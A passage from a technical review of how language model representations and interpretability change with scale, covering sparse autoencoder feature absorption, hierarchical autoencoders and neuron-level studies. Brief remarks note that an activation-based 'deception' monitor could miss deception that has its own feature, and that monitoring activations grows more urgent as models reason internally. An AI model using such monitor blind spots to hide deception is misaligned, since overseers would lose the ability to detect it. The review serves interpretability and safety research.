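These studies compare language models with vision models, so they do not show whether language models become more like each other. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examines this question using words instead of pictures. It covers 23 base models from six families, with 400 million to 32 billion parameters, and adopts Gröger and colleagues' correction.

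In one test, Hu and colleagues put about 300 words into the same sentences and compared how each model arranged them. At matching depths, CKA was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, with an estimator that removes most of the effect of width. It was much lower when they scrambled the contexts or compared the language models with word2vec. Language models therefore share a good deal of global structure, and the word statistics that word2vec captures don't fully explain it. The result is consistent with Hollowell's finding that three sizes of Gemma 2 arrange emotions almost identically. But Hu and colleagues don't report whether the similarity grows with model size, and if small models are already this similar, it may not have much room to grow.

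They did look for an effect of size on how context changes a concept. They took a word's vector in a sentence such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of" followed by the word, and subtracted its vector in a neutral sentence. The result is the shift that the context causes. They measured these shifts for about 1,000 words and compared 16 models with the most capable one, Qwen2.5 32B. The table shows how strongly similarity to that model correlated with size and with scores on the MMLU exam:

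| Measure of similarity between shifts | Correlation with size | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.31 (not significant) | 0.78 |
| Whether the shifts span the same directions | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that similarity follows ability more closely than parameter count. But with only 16 models, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from a slight negative relation to a strong positive one. On the second measure, size did have a significant effect.

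MMLU scores also reflect the quality and age of a model's training data. For example, Ministral 3 3B scores 70.7, while the older Llama 2 13B scores 54.8. Five of the 16 models are smaller versions of Qwen2.5, which probably resemble the 32-billion-parameter version for reasons other than ability. The correlation within those five would be a better test of the effect of size than the correlation across all families.

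A further experiment shows that the shifts carry over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a new word would shift in one model by averaging the shifts of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had shifted similarly to the new word in Qwen2.5 7B. These weights gave better predictions than random weights in Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. All four models are about the same size, so the experiment did not test whether predictions would carry over as well from a small model to a much larger one.

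The words in these tests also don't form a taxonomy. Hu and colleagues chose them mainly by how concrete they are and how many other words have similar meanings. They did not check whether the models place, for example, "robin" under "bird". Two models could therefore score highly and still disagree about which concepts belong to which category.

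## How sparse autoencoders divide a concept hierarchy

Similarity scores can show that two models arrange words alike, but not which concepts either model represents. To find these concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a model's vectors from a learned dictionary of directions, called features. The features can look like a taxonomy, with broad concepts in small dictionaries and narrower ones in large dictionaries. But researchers choose the dictionary's size, and the training objective favours narrow features over broad ones. Differences between two models' features can therefore easily come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

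### Training and dictionary size

To train an autoencoder, a researcher runs text through the model and collects the vectors from one layer, often hundreds of millions of them. An encoder turns each vector $x$ into a list of activations $f$, one per feature, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training minimizes

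$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most activations at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. TopK, a newer type of sparse autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active features per input, so some inputs can use more than others.

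Dictionary size is the number of features in an autoencoder, and it has no fixed relation to model size. Gemma 2 2B has vectors with 2,304 entries, and the public benchmark SAEBench includes autoencoders with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 features for the same layer of that model. The terminology can mislead because many papers call dictionary size "width", and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) refers to the size of the autoencoder when it describes problems that appear "as the model size increases".

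### Splitting in larger dictionaries

Anthropic trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary can correspond to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The model was the same each time, so the narrower features can't be an effect of model size.

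Splitting can remove the parent concept from the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. Each new direction still contains the general punctuation direction, but no single feature represents it. The paper also cites a finding by Patrick Leask and others that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts much like those in the smaller dictionary, but with fewer features active at once. The number of features is therefore a poor estimate of how many concepts a model has.

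Some splits are harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Combining the two gives a detector for the first letter, whether lowercase or capital. The paper also identifies a less visible problem, feature absorption, in which a general feature remains but stops responding to some examples of its concept.

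### Why an "animal" feature can miss dogs

Suppose a model represents every animal with a direction $a$ and adds a second direction $d$ for dogs. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular, so the vector for a dog is $a + d$. An autoencoder can rebuild this vector exactly in two ways:

| Features active for a dog | Sum of activations |
|---|---|
| "Animal" ($a$) and "dog" ($d$) | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
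| One merged feature, $(a+d)/\sqrt2$ | $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ |

The reconstruction error is zero either way, so the merged feature gives a lower loss because its penalty is smaller. An "animal" feature is still necessary for cats and horses, but the total penalty is lowest if that feature is inactive for dogs. The encoder can do this by computing $a\cdot x - d\cdot x$, which is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate the feature most would see many kinds of animal and could easily miss that dogs are absent.

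Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version without fixing the length of the directions. Let $\delta$ be the share of the animal direction that the dog feature takes over, so that its direction becomes $d + \delta a$. The activation of the animal feature on dogs then falls to $1-\delta$, and the average penalty, leaving out $\lambda$, is

$$p_{dog}\,(2-\delta) + p_{other}$$

where $p_{dog}$ is the probability that an input is a dog and $p_{other}$ that it is another animal. Reconstruction is perfect for any $\delta$ from 0 to 1, so training pushes $\delta$ towards 1, where a dog costs 1 instead of 2. If 5% of inputs are dogs and 20% are other animals, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. With directions of length 1, it would fall to 0.27.

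The researchers confirmed this by training small autoencoders on artificial data with four concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one concept occurred only together with another, as dogs do with animals, the feature for the narrower concept absorbed the broader concept's direction.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the parent concept varied slightly between inputs, the parent's feature activated at only 0.22 when the child was present, compared with 1 when the parent appeared alone. It switched off completely when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. When 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, the child still reduced the activation of the parent's feature to 0.67. BatchTopK autoencoders don't penalize the sum of activations, but they also absorb, because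 merging two features leaves room for another.

Not everyone uses the word in this sense. *HiPACE* (2026) calls it absorption when a dictionary keeps a shared direction for a family, such as fruit, and loses the separate features for apple, banana and pear. It derives the penalty weight above which this becomes the cheaper option:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of children active at once and $\alpha$ is the size of each child's difference from the family. The formula comes from comparing the sparsity penalty plus squared error for two options. Keeping only the family direction uses one active feature, which gives a penalty of $\lambda$ and an error of $k\alpha^2$. Keeping the children gives a penalty of $k\lambda$ and no error. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and two active children, the threshold is 0.5. With only one active child there is no threshold, because replacing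 the child with the family direction still uses one feature. By this count, a single word such as "banana" should keep its own feature, while vectors that carry several fruits at once would lose the separate fruit features.

### A test based on first letters

To measure absorption, researchers need a general concept for which they know every correct answer, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letters of tokens. "Short" is a child of "starts with S" by Park and colleagues' set-based definition, though spelling is not much like a taxonomy of animals. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a token's first letter and fitted a linear probe for each letter. They then examined Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders from Google DeepMind with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

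In one autoencoder, a feature at layer 3 detected tokens starting with "S" with an F1 score of 0.81, but was inactive for "short". A different feature responded to "short" in all its forms. Its cosine with the S probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". When the researchers first deleted the feature's component along the S direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. This is strong evidence that the model was using spelling information contained in the "short" feature.

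They turned this into a measurement with three steps:

1. They find the main feature for each letter, or several features if it has split.
2. They collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but for which all of these features are inactive.
3. They estimate how removing each of the other features would change the model's answer. A token counts as absorbed if one feature has by far the largest effect and points at least slightly in the probe's direction.

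The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features share the parent's direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the letter to the position of its answer.

### How common absorption is

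Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The rate rose with dictionary size and fell when more features could be active at once. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same two trends in both ReLU and TopK autoencoders. None of the Gemma Scope features identified first letters as well as a simple linear probe did. Because of absorption, a "deception" feature used in the monitors described in the first section could miss a common form of deception that has its own feature.

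Published rates for Gemma 2 2B vary enormously. Besides Bussmann and colleagues, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) report figures for it:

| Source | Autoencoder | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | BatchTopK, layer 12 | 49% |
| Bussmann and colleagues | Matryoshka, layer 12 | 5% |
| *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* | Standard, layers 10 and 14 | 36% and 33% |
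| *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* | Two layers of the unpruned model | 6% and 7% |

The scoring rules also differ somewhat between papers, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. In those rows, changing only the training method reduced absorption by a factor of ten. A difference of that size between a small and a large model would look like a major effect of scale.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

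The Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, changes the objective so that absorption no longer pays. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the features in a fixed order and require the first 2,048 to rebuild the input on their own. The first 6,144 must do the same, and so on up to the full 65,536. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\sum_{m}\|x-\hat x^{(m)}\|^2$$

where $\hat x^{(m)}$ uses only the first $m$ features.

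In the dog example, suppose "animal" is in the first group and "dog" is in a later one. If the animal feature is inactive for dogs, the first group leaves all of $a+d$ unexplained, and its squared error is 2. If the feature is active, only $d$ remains, and the error is 1. Training therefore favors keeping the animal feature active, and the dog feature only has to add $d$. This works only when the two features are in different groups. If both were in the first 2,048, the original reason for merging them would remain.

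With 40 features active on average, each letter needed an average of one Matryoshka feature, compared with three BatchTopK features. The Matryoshka features also worked better for removing one concept without disturbing others. But they explained 70% of the variance in the model's vectors, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

The improvement is clear in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature responded to "she", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 had specific features for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general feature that still responded to both names.

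As the Matryoshka dictionary for Gemma 2 2B grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, most of its scores held steady or improved, while other types of dictionary often scored worse as they grew. This makes it a better choice for comparing models, but its levels don't measure the model's hierarchy, because the researchers chose the five group sizes and the method would produce five groups for any model. The method also doesn't link a specific parent to its children. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the same features may not reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

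### Matching pursuit

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder instead. A standard encoder computes all activations at once. The paper's encoder uses matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method that picks the direction that best fits the vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

The four-word model from the first section shows the steps. The vector for flower is (2, 1, 0), and the dictionary contains "plant", (1, 0, 0), and "flower", (0, 1, 0). "Plant" fits best, with a dot product of 2. Subtracting 2 times "plant" leaves (0, 1, 0), which is exactly "flower". The remainder after each step is always perpendicular to the direction just removed. This suits the geometry Park and colleagues proposed, in which the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent.

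The steps alone don't rule out absorption, because a merged direction along (2, 1, 0) would explain the flower in one step. But the autoencoder keeps adding features until almost nothing remains, with no target for how many to use. If the strengths of the parent and child vary separately, a merged direction usually leaves a remainder, so merging probably helps less.

Costa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial tree of 20 concepts, with 11 at the top level and three children below each of three of them. They varied the correlation between the directions of concepts at the same level:

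| Correlation | Standard and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Children absorb parents | Sometimes avoids absorption but pushes siblings apart | Recovers the tree exactly |
| 0.3 | Children absorb parents | Inconsistent, and misses correlations between siblings | Recovers the tree exactly |
| 0.6 | Capture some correlations between siblings | Misses correlations between siblings | Recovers part of the structure |
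| 0.9 | Capture some similarity between siblings | Performs worse | Keeps the levels but not the correlations |

The results favour matching pursuit partly because the method assumes right angles between levels, and the artificial data have them. On four real vision models, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than the other autoencoder types with the same number of active features, but this doesn't show that its features formed a correct taxonomy. The language tests were preliminary and used only small models trained on children's stories. Costa and colleagues say they did not intend the method as a superior general-purpose autoencoder.

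### Autoencoders with explicit parents and children

Muchane and colleagues, who include Kiho Park and Victor Veitch from the team behind the WordNet geometry, built the parent–child relation into the autoencoder itself. Each feature in an ordinary top-level dictionary has its own small autoencoder, with 16 or 64 subfeatures. The reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_{j}\Big(z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{up}\,\mathrm{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{down}x\big)\Big)$$

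The sum runs over the 32 active top-level features, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ is its activation. The matrix $\Pi_j^{down}$ maps the input to a space of 4 or 8 dimensions specific to that feature, and $\Pi_j^{up}$ maps the result back. The small autoencoder can activate only one subfeature at a time. If "dog" is a subfeature of "animal", it can be active only when "animal" is, so it can't replace "animal". A frequent word could still get its own top-level feature and absorb a concept that way.

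Muchane and colleagues trained this design on a billion vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It rebuilt the vectors more accurately than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level features, with little extra computation. In the first-letter test, it showed less absorption, and absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. They present these results only as a plot.

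They also tested whether the same meaning activates the same features in different languages. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight, up from 3.1 with a standard autoencoder. French and Spanish versions shared an average of 5.1, up from 4.4. The hierarchy evidently reduced duplication across languages but left much of it in place.

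Some of the learned branches are taxonomies, such as a feature for question words with "what", "where" and "who" below it. Others are closer to topics. For example, the subfeatures of "marriage" include "divorce" and "engagement", which aren't kinds of marriage. The design has two levels, so like the Matryoshka groups, it can't show how deep a model's own hierarchy is.

*Tree SAE* (2026) presents another autoencoder with an explicit tree. With about 6,000 features, the autoencoder had less splitting and absorption than a Matryoshka autoencoder, but with 49,000 the two performed about equally well.

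### Does absorption depend on the size of the model?

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used comparable autoencoders to measure how absorption or splitting changes with model size. This is partly because suitable autoencoders are lacking. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), SAEBench's 252 autoencoders cover only two models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, which come from different families. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports results for the same two models, but uses TopK autoencoders for Pythia and another type for Gemma.

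Comparing models of different sizes requires choosing a dictionary size, even if the autoencoders are otherwise identical. A dictionary of 16,384 features has 21 features per vector entry in Pythia 160M but only 7 in Gemma 2 2B. If the larger model represents more concepts, as the co-occurrence theory predicts for wider models, a dictionary of fixed size will cover a smaller share of them. Fewer words would then have their own features, so the measured absorption could fall even if the model organized its concepts in the same way. Increasing the dictionary size with the model would avoid this problem, but larger dictionaries show more absorption.

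Gemma Scope 2, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) used to study how stable features are, is probably the best resource for testing whether absorption changes with model size. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and each model has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 262,000 features. All the dictionaries use a Matryoshka loss, so absorption may be too low at every model size to detect a trend. Any trend could also be due to the larger models being trained on more text.

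A useful comparison would therefore also train standard autoencoders on models trained on the same text, and report absorption both at a fixed dictionary size and at a fixed number of features per vector entry. It should also test more than spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2. Applying such a test to WordNet categories across several model sizes would show whether "animal" features fail to activate on dogs more or less often in larger models.

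## Whether larger models have proved easier to interpret

A model can arrange its concepts neatly and still be hard to interpret, so ease of interpretation has to be tested separately. Most comparisons of model sizes have used the model's neurons rather than autoencoders, because autoencoders add distortions. In a language model, neurons are the hidden units of each layer's feed-forward block. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from a token's vector, then adds a fixed vector scaled by that number to the token's representation.

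Two studies from 2023 found that larger models were no easier to interpret, and one of them found that explanations got much worse as models grew. In late 2026, several researchers reported that neurons in large models are far more readable than those studies suggested. However, they mostly studied one model at a time, so their results are better evidence about neurons in general than about the effect of scale.

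### Automatic explanations of GPT-2's neurons

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 the passages that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and asked it for a short explanation of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 then read only the explanation and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

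An invented neuron that responds to birds shows how the score depends on the level of the hierarchy that the explanation names:

| Word | Actual activation | Predicted from "birds" | Predicted from "animals" |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| sparrow | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| table | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.98** | **0.57** |

The explanation "animals" isn't absurd, but it names the parent of the right concept and loses almost half the score.

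GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 of them, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives an average score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. A search of the same layer for directions that were easy to explain, whether or not they lined up with single neurons, found directions that averaged 0.718. The layer therefore contained structure that GPT-4 could explain but mostly couldn't find by looking at individual neurons.

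Atkinson and Feucht write that the method's scores "plummet" as the model being explained gets larger. OpenAI's summary of the work suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain.

The decline could be due to the explainer as much as the models. Leo Gao, one of the researchers, noticed that the explanations tended to be too broad. If neurons in larger models respond to narrower concepts, an explainer that keeps naming the broader parent concept would score lower even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. Even GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did, so these results are a lower limit on how interpretable the neurons were.

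Explanations with high scores can still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons in GPT-2 XL activated on all and only the text that matched their explanations, and whether changing a neuron changed how the model used the concept. Even the explanations GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates and little or no causal effect. A network with random weights, which has learned nothing, can get good explanation scores. A trend in such scores is therefore weak evidence about how well people understand models of different sizes.

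### A test with people and vision models

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested interpretability with human participants. They had two reasons to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. Models trained on more images make decisions more like people's, and having more units reduces the need for one unit to represent several concepts.

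The researchers compared nine image models with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters. Some had learned from about a million labelled images, others from 400 million images with captions. For each of 767 randomly chosen units, participants saw nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new images activated it more. The researchers collected over 130,000 answers and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

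Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The oldest and smallest model, GoogLeNet, did at least as well as the newest ones. Training on 400 million images made no overall difference, although it seemed to make later layers easier to interpret and earlier ones harder.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images were the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images for two of the models, performance dropped sharply. Performance fell almost to chance when the examples were artificial images, generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible.

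The largest of the nine models has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the models differ in design as well as size. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with an automatic measure that agreed well with their answers, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units, and a model's units also tended to become less interpretable as its accuracy improved during training. Accuracy isn't the same as size, but these findings make it unlikely that the earlier result was due to the choice of nine models.

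### The reassessment of neurons in 2026

Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026) that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They had found many polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition. Cammarata thinks the best-known examples came from flawed designs and weak tools.

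The main example is InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Researchers had been able to make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with newer design features, keeping the size and training images the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This conflicts with the human study by Zimmermann and colleagues, where newer designs did no better than GoogLeNet. The results may differ partly because that study sampled units from many layers. Its participants also only had to separate extreme images, whereas Cammarata judged whether all the things a neuron responds to belong together.

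Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable throughout. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many specific kinds of car. This is very close to the co-occurrence theory's prediction that wider models add finer branches. Unlike feature splitting in autoencoders, the pattern can't be an artefact of dictionary size, because the neurons belong to the model. But "broadly readable" is the judgement of a researcher with a hypothesis to defend, and the essay is explicitly informal.

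Cammarata's best-known figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. About 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic.

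The 90% depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and notes that including weaker activations brings in more loosely related material. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. This could be one concept with a fuzzy edge or several concepts. Typicality raises a similar question, since people also disagree about where a category ends.

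*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is easy because a description can pass even if it is too broad. "Animals" would pass for a neuron that responds only to birds, since random text rarely mentions either. In a harder test, the researchers used the descriptions to simulate activations token by token. They switched a neuron off, put the simulated activations in its place, and repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

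*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes the word "John" in response to both a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the Bible (John, the author of the fourth Gospel). It looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

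A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether such neurons are useful. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These findings don't establish a trend with size. The 90% estimate and the companion paper's results each come from a single Qwen model, and the 1% figure is one overall rate. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. If those results hold, individual neurons don't become less readable as models grow, contrary to what the 2023 scores seemed to show. The explainers of 2026 are also far better than GPT-4, so the comparison with 2023 reflects changes in tools as well as in models.

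### A smaller share of neurons but a larger number

Even if every neuron were easy to read, a larger model might use so many that its behaviour was harder to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researchers inneratom-ai (2026) measured this in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They started from a result in Goodfire's companion paper, where Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

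inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in every model and measured how many neurons it had to keep per token:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

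In all four families, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

The comparison is slightly unfair to larger models because they start with a lower error. If a small model had an error of 3.0 and a large one 2.0, a 2.9% rise would be 0.087 for the small model but only 0.058 for the large one. Some of the extra neurons may be needed only to meet this stricter standard. It would be useful to repeat the test with the same absolute rise for every model.

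An interpreter also rarely needs to explain everything a model does with a token. To learn why a model called a robin a bird, an interpreter can look for the small set of neurons that affect that answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that such sets can be as small with neurons as with autoencoder features. Whether they stay small in much larger models is a separate question, and probably the more important one for practical work.

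Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may also look sparser than it is, because Tigges and colleagues left one expert that processes every token untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12%.

### Less interference or more concepts

Superposition gives a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. As the section on WordNet explained, random directions overlap less in wider vectors, with an average squared cosine of $1/d$ at width $d$. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose this as an explanation for why larger models predict text better. They trained small networks to store many features in few dimensions and controlled the amount of superposition. Networks with little superposition represented only the most common features,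 and their error depended on how common the omitted features were. When superposition was strong, the networks represented every feature, using overlapping directions, and their error fell roughly in proportion to $1/d$. Open language models followed the same pattern in both the overlaps between their unembedding vectors and their prediction error.

Suppose a researcher detects a concept by taking the dot product of a model's vector with the concept's direction. The result should be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. If $k$ other concepts are present, each with strength 1 and a random direction, their overlaps add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With a cutoff of 0.5, a model that stores 100,000 concepts would give this many false detections per token:

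| Width | Concepts present | Standard deviation of the noise | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.2 | 620 |
| 4,000 | 40 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 160 | 0.2 | 620 |

If the wider model stored a million concepts but still used only 40 at a time, it would give about 0.3 false detections, far fewer than the narrow one. An increase in the number of concepts present together cancels the benefit of width.

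If the number of concepts present at once grows more slowly than width, probes and features should become cleaner in larger models, though there may be many more features to label. If it grows as fast as width, a larger model is just as noisy as a smaller one, and each explanation has more parts.

The neuron counts give only a rough idea of which is happening. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and a width of 640, and the largest has 62 layers and a width of 5,376. The number of neurons needed in an average layer rises from about 780 to 4,600, which is proportionally less than the growth in width. But each layer adds to the vectors from earlier layers, and the total over all layers rises from about 22 neurons per vector entry to 53. Several neurons may also contribute to the same concept, so counting neurons doesn't count concepts.

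Liu, Liu and Gore's test on language models can't establish whether larger models are easier to interpret, because it treats tokens as the features. Models in one family usually share a vocabulary, so the number of features in the test stays fixed as width grows. But the middle layers of a larger model may represent many concepts that have no token of their own.

Concepts in a hierarchy also don't have random directions. Suppose a model represents robin as $a + r$ and sparrow as $a + s$, where $a$ is the shared bird direction and all three components are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine between robin and sparrow is then 0.5 at any width. Extra width reduces accidental overlap between unrelated concepts such as robins and tax law, but a researcher who wants to detect robins without detecting sparrows still has to remove the shared component first.

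*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) describes superposition as an obstacle to reading a model's weights, because a neuron can contribute to different features in different contexts. Even accurate descriptions of single neurons may therefore not be enough to work out how the neurons affect one another.

### Carrying interpretations from small models to large ones

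Researchers can't simply copy a direction from a small model into a large one, because the two models' vectors have different widths and unrelated coordinates. Instead, they run the same text through both models and fit a map from the small model's vectors to the large one's:

$$h_{large} \approx A\,h_{small} + b$$

A concept direction $v$ in the small model then becomes $Av$ in the large one.

Two papers from 2025 report that features found in one model can be transferred fairly well to a model of a different size. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues found that directions for steering a small model's behaviour also worked in a larger one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred probes, steering directions and whole autoencoders between sizes. Starting from a transferred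 autoencoder could halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model. These results agree with the evidence that models of different sizes share much of their structure, though some kinds of feature transferred better than others.

The directions the map can produce span no more dimensions than the small model's width. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, that would be at most 640 of 5,376 dimensions, or 12%. If larger models mainly add finer branches, a transferred direction for "car" may work well while the directions for particular kinds of car lie outside the space the map can reach. Testing the map on familiar concepts therefore doesn't measure how many new ones it misses.

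Some neurons respond to the same things in separately trained models, and these shared neurons become more selective as models grow. Their number increases with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons, so they make up a shrinking share. Labels for a small model's shared neurons would therefore cover a smaller fraction of the neurons in larger models.

Most of this evidence comes from open models, while the strongest models are closed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether the neuron methods work on the labs' unpublished designs, but expects at least some of them to. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards uses that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason, according to Lindsey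 (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations.
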